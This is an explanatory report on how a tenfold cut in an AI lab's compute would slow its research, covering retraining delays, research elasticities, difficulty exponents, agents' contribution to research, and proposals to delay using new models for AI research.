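Restarts might matter more once AI does all the research and software improves much faster, because a training run that takes months could then delay everything else. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a central estimate that, without retraining, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, the lab must also halve the length of its runs to double the pace, which it can do by using a sixth doubling to train an equally good model with half the compute. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace takes about 20% more software doublings. The increase would be larger if fewer doublings were needed without retraining. For example, a lab that would have needed one would now need two.

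This argument assumes that training runs get shorter gradually. Forethought also built simple spreadsheet models in which AI takes over research while runs are still long. It used them to calculate how long software would take to improve without limit, which is a mathematical end point that no real lab would reach.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
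|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the version with retraining, the lab keeps its old weights and trains one model continuously with half its compute. Each unit of compute counts at the efficiency the lab has when it uses that unit, as in E' = T·S. The version without retraining applies every discovery to the whole model at once, which amounts to multiplying the stock. The two- to threefold difference therefore comes mostly from having to train discoveries into a model, and restarting from scratch would increase it.

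A sudden cut resembles the spreadsheet case more than the gradual one, because it immediately makes every training run take ten times as long. The lab needs 3.3 doublings of software efficiency to bring a run of the same size back to its old length, and it can't also use those doublings to train a better model.

### Adding restarts to an estimate

An analyst can include restarts by estimating the chance p that the lab needs one before it reaches the target:

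slowdown factor = (t₁ + p·r₁) / (t₀ + p·r₀)

Here t₁ and t₀ are the times to reach the target with and without the cut if no restart is needed, and r₁ and r₀ are the delays that a restart would add in each case. OpenAI drew its gains from one base model for about 18 months. If a lab with its full compute restarts every 18 to 24 months, the chance that it will need a restart to reach a target six months away is between a quarter and a third.

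In an example with a sixfold slowdown, t₀ is 6 months, t₁ is 36 months, and a restart takes 4 months with full compute. If the lab must restart soon after the cut, before its software has improved, r₁ is 40 months. If p is 1/4, the expected time is then 46 months with the cut and 7 months without it, so the slowdown factor rises from 6 to 6.6. A later restart raises the factor less. Once a cut lab has settled into a sixfold slowdown, its software is 10/6 times as efficient as that of an equally capable uncut lab. Its restart then takes 24 months, six times as long as with full compute, so the factor stays at 6.

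The factor rises more if only the cut lab has to restart, for instance because it has kept the same weights so long that they stop learning. The expected times are then 46 months and 6 months, a factor of 7.7. An analyst who takes t₀ from past trends should not add r₀ to it, because those trends already include the time labs spent on new base models. The sixfold factor then already allows 24 months for a restart, so the analyst needs to add only the extra 16 months that an early restart takes. If the chance of an early restart is a quarter, this adds 4 months to the expected 36.

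r₁ and r₀ should include only the time that a restart delays the lab's best model. A lab can train a new base while it improves the old one, and it can shorten the run by taking chips from experiments. If the example lab used half its chips for a 10^26-operation run instead of a tenth, the run would take three and a half months instead of 17, but its other research would lose nearly half its chips.

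## Estimating how much research slows with fewer experiments

Labs use most of their R&D compute to test new methods, so a lab that loses chips also discovers better methods more slowly. A researcher usually tries a new idea on small models first, training one with the change and one without it. If the change helps, the lab repeats the comparison on larger models, and the few ideas that keep working go into a final training run. With a tenth of its chips, a lab can run a tenth as many tests of the same size, or the same number of much smaller ones. But it can choose its tests more carefully and stop unpromising ones sooner, so its research should slow by less than a factor of ten.

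How much research slows depends on the elasticity of research effort to experiment compute, which is the percentage by which research effort changes when experiment compute changes by 1% and nothing else changes. Doubling research effort here means doubling the rate at which software efficiency grows, at a given level of difficulty. If the elasticity is a constant e, a tenfold cut in experiment compute divides research effort by 10^e. Research then doesn't slow if e is 0, slows by a factor of 3.2 if e is 0.5, and slows tenfold if e is 1.

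### Asking researchers

The elasticity of 0.4 used earlier comes from interviews and informal polls. Forecasters asked AI researchers how much slower they would work with a tenth of the compute once they had adapted. The forecasters combined the answers with some guesses of their own and settled on 2.5 times slower. The AI Futures Model applies the same figure to increases in compute, so ten times as much experiment compute raises research effort 2.5-fold.

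Other researchers expect compute to matter more. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who guessed that the programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". That implies an elasticity of 0.7. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI, assumes 0.5.

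Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies about a company that replaces each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster than a human. Even with 900 times as much thinking, they expected limited compute for experiments to hold progress back. This supports the view that experiments matter, but the interviews asked about adding researchers, so they don't show how much a lab would slow down if it lost chips.

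All these answers are weak evidence, because few people gave them and hardly anyone at a leading lab has worked through a sudden tenfold cut. A researcher may know how a week without chips affects one project but not how a whole company would reorganise. Researchers also compete for chips inside their companies, which may lead them to overstate how much they need.

### Reading the elasticity from budgets

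A second method estimates the relative effects of compute and staff from how a lab divides its research budget between them. If the lab has divided it as well as possible, an extra dollar produces the same progress whether it goes to compute or salaries, because otherwise the lab would gain by moving money from one to the other. Suppose it spends $60 of every $100 on compute and $40 on staff. A 1% increase in compute then costs 60 cents and a 1% increase in staff costs 40 cents, so their effects on progress are also in the ratio 60 to 40. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues derive this result formally in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They point out that even if a lab divides its budget imperfectly, the shares still reflect what its managers believe about these effects.

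Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied the method to OpenAI's 2024 budget of $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. Compute made up 59% of that total, or about 75% after they counted only research staff, added staff equity and used a broader definition of R&D. Their central estimate of 67% implies that a tenfold cut slows research by a factor of 4.7. The result depends heavily on what counts as research compute. Epoch AI later put OpenAI's R&D compute outside final training runs at about $4.5 billion, which would raise compute's share to 87% before counting staff equity.

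Budget shares show how important compute is relative to people, but not how much faster research goes when a lab doubles both. Doubling both probably produces less than twice the progress, because teams duplicate work and some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. If it makes research only 1.5 times as fast, the combined elasticity is about 0.6, and compute's share of that is 0.67 × 0.6, or 0.4. The polls and the budgets may therefore be consistent.

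Labs could measure the elasticity much better than outsiders. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. They also suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, which would provide stronger evidence but cost more.

### Whether researchers can replace chips

A single elasticity may not hold across a tenfold cut, because chips can become more valuable as they become scarcer. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers and 1,000 chips. If every researcher needs ten chips to do anything useful (economists call such inputs perfect complements), losing 900 chips leaves 90 researchers idle and research slows tenfold. If one researcher's thinking can always replace ten chips (perfect substitutes), the lab goes from the equivalent of 200 researchers to 110, and research slows by a factor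 of only 1.8.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes the cases in between. It is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they measured compute in raw operations, σ was 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes. When they instead measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. In theory, σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and compute are perfect complements.

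The two results differ because a single computing operation became cheaper while a large experiment became more expensive. As the price of compute fell sharply relative to wages, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, which buyers do when they can easily replace other inputs with one that has become cheaper. But models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share on those experiments too, as buyers do when they can't replace an input that has become more expensive.

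The data don't show which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute. This keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The first estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. A different method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make the inputs weak complements.

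Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) objects to counting only near-frontier experiments. The largest training runs grew much faster over the past decade than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size. If progress depended on them, it should have slowed, but it didn't. The essay argues that researchers can often extrapolate from smaller tests, and its most likely range for σ is about 0.83 to 1.

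The table shows how much a tenfold cut in compute slows research when the staff stay the same. The last two columns assume different elasticities for small changes in compute before the cut.

| How compute and researchers combine | σ | Research slows by, if e starts at 0.4 | Research slows by, if e starts at 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | 2.58 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Constant elasticity | 1 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
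| Low end of Forethought's range | 0.83 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| An estimate for US manufacturing | 0.7 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Perfect complements | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Whether σ is 0.83 or 1 matters a great deal in forecasts that assume unlimited AI researchers and a fixed number of chips. Forethought calculates that at 0.83, research could never go more than about 30 times faster than today, while at 1 its speed has no limit. But for a tenfold cut in chips, the choice between the two values changes the slowdown by less than a fifth.

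Complementarity also makes it risky to estimate the effect of a cut from researchers' answers about extra compute. With a σ of 0.5 and an initial elasticity of 0.4, ten times as many chips would make a lab's research only 1.6 times as fast, but a tenth as many would slow it by a factor of 4.6.

After a cut, the number of large experiments a lab can run depends on which model it wants to improve. If it keeps developing its saved model, a test close to that model's size takes as much compute as before, so the lab can run only a tenth as many. If it switches to models that take a tenth as much compute to train, it can run as many near-full-size tests as before, but it will be developing methods for weaker models.

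### How much compute past innovations needed

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop 36 pretraining improvements later used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of their day. For each improvement, Barnett added up the training runs in the paper that introduced it. Half of the improvements could have been developed with no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with only eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no training, because they make a computer do the same mathematics more efficiently, but some of these still need many chips at once, for instance to test a way of dividing a model among them.

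The experiments behind the Transformer, the architecture that nearly all current language models use, took about 4 × 10^19 operations. The example lab's remaining 87,000 H100-equivalents could do that many in two seconds at a quarter of full speed. A tenfold cut therefore doesn't stop the lab from having and trying ideas like this.

However, among improvements that needed a significant amount of computation, the amount grew 2.5-fold a year. If this continues, the median will reach 10^24 operations in 2028, which would take all of the example lab's remaining compute about 13 hours. At this growth rate, a tenfold cut sets back the size of experiment a lab can run by about two and a half years.

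Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow the discovery of better methods dramatically. His figures cover only published experiments, which leaves out most failures and much of the later large-scale testing. If a lab makes a hundred attempts for every success, and each attempt uses 10^24 operations, then each success takes all of the lab's R&D compute for 5 days before the cut and 53 days after it. But researchers with few chips would run smaller tests and give up on bad ideas earlier. The study also leaves out secret methods and everything after pretraining. It is good evidence that a lab can start many useful projects with few chips, but it doesn't show how many the lab could finish.

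### Improvements that pay off only at large scale

Some improvements hardly help small models but help large ones a great deal. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and the combined reduction from all those tested was less than tenfold. An influential earlier estimate put the total gain in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

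They found much of the missing gain by comparing Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network, at several sizes. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, their results show that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10^16. Extending such trends to runs of about 10^22 operations, the trend size for notable models in 2023, gave a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

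This makes small tests less reliable. In the comparison above, the Transformer's advantage grew about 2.6-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. Suppose a future improvement follows the same pattern and makes a full-size run 20 times as efficient. In a test with a thousandth of the compute, it would make training only about 1.1 times as efficient, which a researcher might dismiss as noise. Other ideas can look good in small tests and fail at large scale. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has seen many such cases. A lab without enough compute for large tests will therefore miss some good ideas and adopt some bad ones.

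Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once a lab lacks the training compute to take advantage of them. From then on, a lab with fixed compute makes no further progress, no matter how good its research is. In that case, the slowdown formula given earlier would underestimate the effect of a cut, because it assumes that better software can always make up for some of the lost training.

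The evidence for large effects of scale comes from very small models. Gundlach and colleagues trained networks with at most 29 million weights and extrapolated the results to runs several orders of magnitude larger. They ran no experiments on training data or reinforcement learning. Models improved a lot in 2025 without much growth in training compute, and Epoch AI thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. A lab with a good saved model can test a new post-training method on it in a short run. Testing a new architecture at full size takes far more compute because the lab has to train a new model.

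### How quickly improvements get harder to find

The difficulty exponent, b, sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. Analysts estimate it by comparing the growth of research effort with the growth of software efficiency. If software efficiency rises at a steady percentage rate, research effort must be growing just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. This means that

b = growth rate of research effort / growth rate of software efficiency

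Ho and Whitfill provide the figures for a calculation based on OpenAI between 2022 and 2025.

1. Compute spending grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year, or 3.7-fold, and staff at 0.85, or 2.3-fold.
2. With weights of 0.67 for compute and 0.33 for staff, research inputs grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 a year.
3. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1 a year, or threefold.
4. Dividing 1.15 by 1.1 gives a b of about 1.05.

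Cunningham and colleagues get b = 1 in the same way, from threefold growth in both inputs and software. Counting research papers instead of staff and chips gives central estimates below 1 for language models, computer vision and game-playing systems, with wide margins of error. Paper counts are a poor measure of effort because they leave out unpublished work and ideas from other fields. Counts of a lab's own staff and chips also leave out the outside research it benefits from. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has grown more slowly than the labs have. If so, total effort has grown more slowly than the labs' own inputs, and b is lower.

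The calculation assumes that doubling all inputs doubles research effort. An analyst who prefers an elasticity of 0.4 because large teams are less efficient has to apply the same reduction to b. If doubling all inputs makes research only 1.5 times as fast, research effort grew at 0.69 a year instead of 1.15, and b is about 0.6. Combining an elasticity of 0.4 with a b of 1 is reasonable only if software improves about twofold a year or there is other evidence that research is quickly getting harder.

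### The pace of software progress

The growth rate of software efficiency is the least certain number in this calculation. Published estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

Two methods give estimates at the low end. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold a year from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, get about 3.5-fold from the relation between training compute and the length of tasks that models can complete.

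The high estimates come from tracking the least compute any developer needs to match an older model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a separate trend for each level of capability, using the models that reached that level with the least compute. The compute needed falls 60-fold a year by one way of averaging these trends, and 16-fold by their median. These figures are probably too high for a leading lab. Developers can match an old model with little compute by training on the output of a stronger one, but a lab that already has the strongest model can't use that method to get further ahead.

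In Epoch AI's February 2026 review of this evidence, Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The interval is wide partly because labs keep their training compute secret, which leaves few models to compare. Many studies also assume that all labs have equally good software at any one time, and correcting for this could change the result substantially in either direction. Most of the data concern pretraining, although much of the recent progress came from RL.

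The next table applies the slowdown formula to a tenfold cut at different rates of software progress. The first pair of columns uses the unadjusted growth of inputs at OpenAI, and the second pair applies the discount for large teams.

| Growth in software efficiency per year | b, if e = 0.67 | Long-run slowdown | b, if e = 0.4 | Long-run slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.7 | 7.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
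| 3-fold | 1.0 | 6.9 | 0.6 | 4.3 |
| 10-fold | 0.5 | 6.0 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| 50-fold | 0.3 | 5.6 | 0.2 | 3.1 |

Faster software progress implies a lower b, which reduces the slowdown. It also shortens the period just after the cut when progress is slowest. The pace of software progress was the largest source of uncertainty in the simulations described earlier. In this simpler calculation, the elasticity matters at least as much, partly because a lower elasticity also comes with a lower b.

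The growth rates of research inputs and software progress should come from the same period. METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 suggests that software progress has accelerated, but research effort has been growing faster too. Cunningham and colleagues note that the share of OpenAI's research compute that went to running its own coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Dividing the growth of inputs before 2025 by the pace of software progress in 2026 would therefore underestimate b.

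### Values for different labs

The elasticity depends on how large a lab's tests need to be, and the difficulty exponent depends on how much its field has left to discover. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most double its efficiency, so a lab that works mainly on such software will soon run out of improvements. A new kind of training may have many easy improvements left. The low elasticity in the table corresponds to Whitfill and Wu's result for raw compute, and the high elasticity corresponds to the Gemini researcher's guess and the budget shares.

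| Parameter | Value | Effect | Lab it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity, low | 0.25 | A tenfold cut slows research 1.8-fold | Works mostly on data, post-training and faster code, and can trust small tests |
| Elasticity, middle | 0.5 | 3.2-fold | Tries most ideas on small models and confirms a few at large scale |
| Elasticity, high | 0.7 | 5-fold | Develops new architectures and pretraining methods that it has to test on large models |
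| Difficulty exponent, low | 0.3 | Tenfold better software requires 2 times the effort to keep up the pace | Works in a young field where efficiency rises tenfold a year or more |
| Difficulty exponent, middle | 0.6 | 4 times the effort | Combines new kinds of training with an established pretraining recipe |
| Difficulty exponent, high | 1 | 10 times the effort | Refines mature methods, with gains of threefold a year or less |

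The middle values suit a large general-purpose lab like the one in the example. After a cut, such a lab can lower its elasticity by moving researchers to ideas that take little compute to test, but it will then use up those ideas sooner, and more will be harder to find. The lab will also slow down less if it is the only one to lose chips, because it can adopt methods that rivals and universities publish. If every leading lab loses chips at once, they will all have fewer new methods to adopt.

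## Estimating how much existing models help as researchers

After a cut, the lab still has AI agents that can write code, launch experiments and analyse the results. They probably make up for only a small part of the loss, because they run on the same scarce chips as the experiments, and much of their work is preparing more experiments.

The slowdown factor compares the lab with one that has the same agents but kept all its chips. If agents double research effort at both labs, both reach the target sooner and the factor stays the same. Agents lower the factor only if they help more when chips are scarce.

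### Why more agents bring less and less

Suppose a project takes four days of coding and analysis and four days of running on the chips. Agents that do the coding and analysis ten times as fast shorten the project from 8 days to 4.4. With a tenth of the chips, the run takes 40 days, and the same agents shorten the project only from 44 days to 40.4. The lab can start other projects while it waits, but those projects need the same chips.

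In the AI Futures Model, a hundredfold increase in coding labour about doubles research effort. If experiment compute stays the same, no amount of coding labour can raise it more than 15-fold. One curve that fits both figures is

research effort = (0.173 · L^(−0.07) + 0.827)^(−1/0.07)

where L is coding labour as a multiple of its starting level.

| Coding labour | Research effort | Gain from each added unit of labour |
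|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – |
| 10 | 1.5 | 5% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 0.07% |
| 10,000 | 3.4 | 0.008% |
| Unlimited | 15 | – |

One unit is the amount of coding labour the lab had at the start. At an elasticity of 0.4, a tenfold loss of experiment compute reduces research effort 2.5-fold. On this curve, the lab would need roughly 600 times as much coding labour to offset that loss. The curve excludes the judgement used to choose experiments, which the model treats separately.

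### Agents need chips too

According to OpenAI's November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, the company's median researcher used $2,400 of agents a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 a day. At $2 per chip-hour, $2,400 rents 50 H100s for a full day. If the computing costs half the list price and the example lab has 1,000 researchers, their agents occupy 25,000 chips, which is 3% of the lab's R&D compute before the cut and 29% after it. The true share would be higher, because the heaviest users pull the average well above the median.

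Suppose AI does all the coding and the lab cuts both its agents and its experiments tenfold. On the curve above, losing nine tenths of its coding labour reduces research effort 1.5-fold, and losing the experiments as well brings the reduction to 3.8-fold. With a difficulty exponent of 1, the long-run formula gives a 6.2-fold slowdown, close to the sixfold median in the simulations. If people did half the coding, the same cut in agents would reduce research effort only 1.1-fold, and the overall slowdown would be 5.3-fold, close to the simulated median for a cut two years before the Automated Coder milestone.

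If a lab's agents use few chips, it does better to keep all of the agents. In the example, ignoring final training runs, this leaves 62,000 chips for experiments, down from 845,000. Research effort falls 2.8-fold instead of 3.8-fold, and the slowdown is 5.3-fold instead of 6.2-fold.

### Getting more from each experiment

Agents could help more by making each experiment more useful. Suppose one idea in 20 works, fully testing an idea takes one unit of compute, and bugs ruin a quarter of all runs.

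| Improvement, added to those above it | Compute per successful idea |
|---|---|
| None | 27 units |
| Agents catch the bugs before a run starts | 20 units |
| Better choice of ideas, so that one in ten works | 10 units |
| Small tests, at a fifth of the compute, screen out the failures | 3 units |

Together these savings would almost offset a tenfold cut. But labs already try most ideas on small models, and a lab with its full compute would also use its agents to catch bugs and choose ideas. Only the savings a lab makes because of the cut lower the slowdown factor. Small tests also miss improvements that help only at large scale.

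Running models more efficiently helps less. If better software lets each chip run twice as many agents, coding labour doubles, but research effort rises by about 12%.

How well agents choose experiments therefore matters more than how many agents there are, and the evidence on how well they choose is mixed. OpenAI estimates that its agents complete 79% of the tasks in monitoring training runs on their own, which should help them catch failing runs early, but only 35% of the tasks in launching runs. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, for GPT-6.2 Astra, some described working out ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights.

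IFP, a US think tank, cites a more striking result from Anthropic. The company's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. That problem had a clear score, unlike the choice of a lab's next research direction.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test that counts the cost of experiment compute as well as labour. METR set six models to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already made 33 times faster. People needed about $2,500 of work for each further 1% gain. With up to $10,000 per run for agents and chips, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models made no real gain. Agents were better value than people only for budgets up to $3,300. The strongest models of late 2026 are well ahead of these, but the result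 shows that an agent can cost less than a person for small improvements and still cost more for large ones.

### Code written and research sped up

AI now writes most of the code at leading labs. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's code output had risen eightfold, and Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what this implies for research. He divides a researcher's work into coding and everything else, and assumes researchers move their time to wherever it adds most. If the two kinds of work are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 0.5, coding must have become at least 23 times as fast to produce an eightfold rise in code (METR, 2026). If one kind of work can replace the other more easily, a smaller speed-up is enough.

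The table applies this reasoning to several values, for researchers who used to spend half their time on code.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up behind eightfold code | Increase in a researcher's total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 115-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 2.9-fold |

Eight times the code therefore means a bit less than three times the output per researcher, whichever value is right. Kwa stresses that this is his own view and that some colleagues disagree. The estimate also assumes that the extra code is worth writing. Research speeds up by less than output per researcher rises, because the number of experiments doesn't grow. If a 1% rise in labour speeds up research by 0.33%, in line with the share of OpenAI's budget spent on people, 2.7 times the output makes research 1.4 times as fast.

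Other measurements from 2026 also shrink as they get closer to the finished model.

| Measure | Change | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Working time of agents per researcher | 11-fold, May to October | OpenAI |
| Productivity, as staff report it | About 12-fold, compared with no AI | Users of Anthropic's best internal model |
| Value of own work, as workers report it | 1.4- to 2-fold | METR survey |
| Growth of capability index | 1.9-fold since October 2025 | Anthropic |
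| Growth of capability index | 1.2-fold, against Epoch AI's trend | OpenAI |
| Pace of progress | No significant speed-up | Google DeepMind |

The Indian Express reports that the productivity figure comes from interviews and informal polls. Workers surveyed by METR (2026) thought AI had tripled their speed but raised the value of their work by much less. METR suspects that even their estimate of the added value is too high.

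The fullest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's models improve about 1.9 times as fast as before. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. That would mean AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If staff really are 12 times as productive, a 1% rise in labour speeds up progress by only about 0.2%, close to the 0.15% that the AI Futures Model implies for coding labour.

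Both numbers could be well off. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help other developers go faster. He also said that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that is hard to determine precisely.

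OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller effect. Its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against 14 in Epoch AI's own trend, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. Losing that much would slow research by 13% at an elasticity of 0.4 and by 21% at 0.67, so the median answer implies that the agents are worth a speed-up of roughly 15% to 27%. But staff may have assumed they could fall back on older agents, in which case the answer understates the value of AI as a whole. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (2026), warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with the growth in code and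 experiments.

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. But at the end of November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements could both be true if improvements are getting harder to find and agents have kept progress from slowing, so a steady pace does not show that a lab could do without its agents.

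Independent benchmarks don't resolve the disagreement. IFP notes that Epoch AI's data showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. In April, Epoch AI had found faster progress on three of four measures, but traced it to reasoning models. Those models come from a new kind of training, so the faster progress isn't a sign that agents speed up research.

Controlled experiments would be better evidence than any of this, but the best ones cover open-source programmers, not lab researchers. METR randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a later round (METR 2026), tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first study and 4% less for new recruits, though both confidence intervals include no effect. The later round may also have missed the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI, so the true gain could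 be much larger.

Tests of the models show faster improvement than any of these studies of work. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models usually match or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks. Yet Naam calculates that agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Real tasks are also vaguer than test tasks, and people at a lab know its systems better than the outsiders whom METR times, so the figures from inside the labs are a better guide to research speed.

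### Fast progress on fixed compute

Forethought's researchers think that agents could eventually do far more than speed up coding. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model a lab whose AI can do all the work of its human researchers while its compute stays constant. Better software makes the AI researchers more productive, and they in turn improve the software:

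S' = a · R^λ · S^(1−β), with R = L^α · C^(1−α) and L proportional to S

S is software efficiency. R combines cognitive labour L with experiment compute C, and α is the weight of labour. The exponent λ, which is below 1, allows for duplicated work. β is the difficulty exponent, called b earlier, and a is a constant.

In these equations, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the one before. If λα is 0.3, for example, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last when β is 0.25, and 15% more when β is 0.5. Progress accelerates if the ratio λα/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Davidson and Houlden estimate this ratio at between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

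Their other main inputs are the speed-up on the day the AI researchers start work (2-fold to 32-fold, with a median of 8) and the room left for software to improve (6 to 16 orders of magnitude). They estimate a roughly 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and a roughly 20% chance that more than ten years would. Since they attribute half of recent progress to software, three years of overall progress means six years' worth of software gains. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

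A tenfold compute cut has mixed effects on this lab. An eightfold speed-up from 900 times as much labour (Forethought's 30 fast-thinking copies of each employee) implies an elasticity of research speed to labour of about 0.3. With a tenth of the chips for agents, the lab has 90 times the labour, which at that elasticity gives a fourfold speed-up. If the loss of experiments then slows research 2.5-fold, the lab still does research 1.6 times as fast as it did with human researchers and all its chips.

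But a lab with the same agents and no compute cut would do research 8 times as fast. The cut slows research fivefold. It would have slowed a lab of human researchers less, because agents now do the work of people whom the cut would not have affected. With a difficulty exponent of 0.25, research slows by a factor of 5.7 in the long run.

Experiment compute cancels out of the formula that compares successive doublings. A cut makes every doubling take proportionally longer but doesn't change whether progress accelerates, so a lab that was heading for an intelligence explosion would still reach one, but later.

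All this assumes that labour can keep replacing experiments at a constant rate, however few experiments there are. Davidson, one of the model's two creators, reconsiders that assumption in *Updates from METR report* (2026). Anthropic's labour grew much faster than before while its compute grew no faster, and progress still roughly doubled. If experiments had already been a hard limit, the extra labour would have made little difference. Davidson still finds it plausible that compute becomes a bottleneck later, and that better algorithms depend on ever larger training runs. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the study, according to the passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's compute was also growing throughout, so its experience is weak evidence about a lab that has just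 lost nine tenths of its chips.

### Rules on using new models for research

Some proposals directly restrict the use of new models for AI research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen, according to The Straits Times (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). The commitment, as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), covers only models that advance the frontier and only research that aims to make future models more capable, so safety research with a new model can start at once. Häggström, a critic of the company, considers 14 days far too short to matter.

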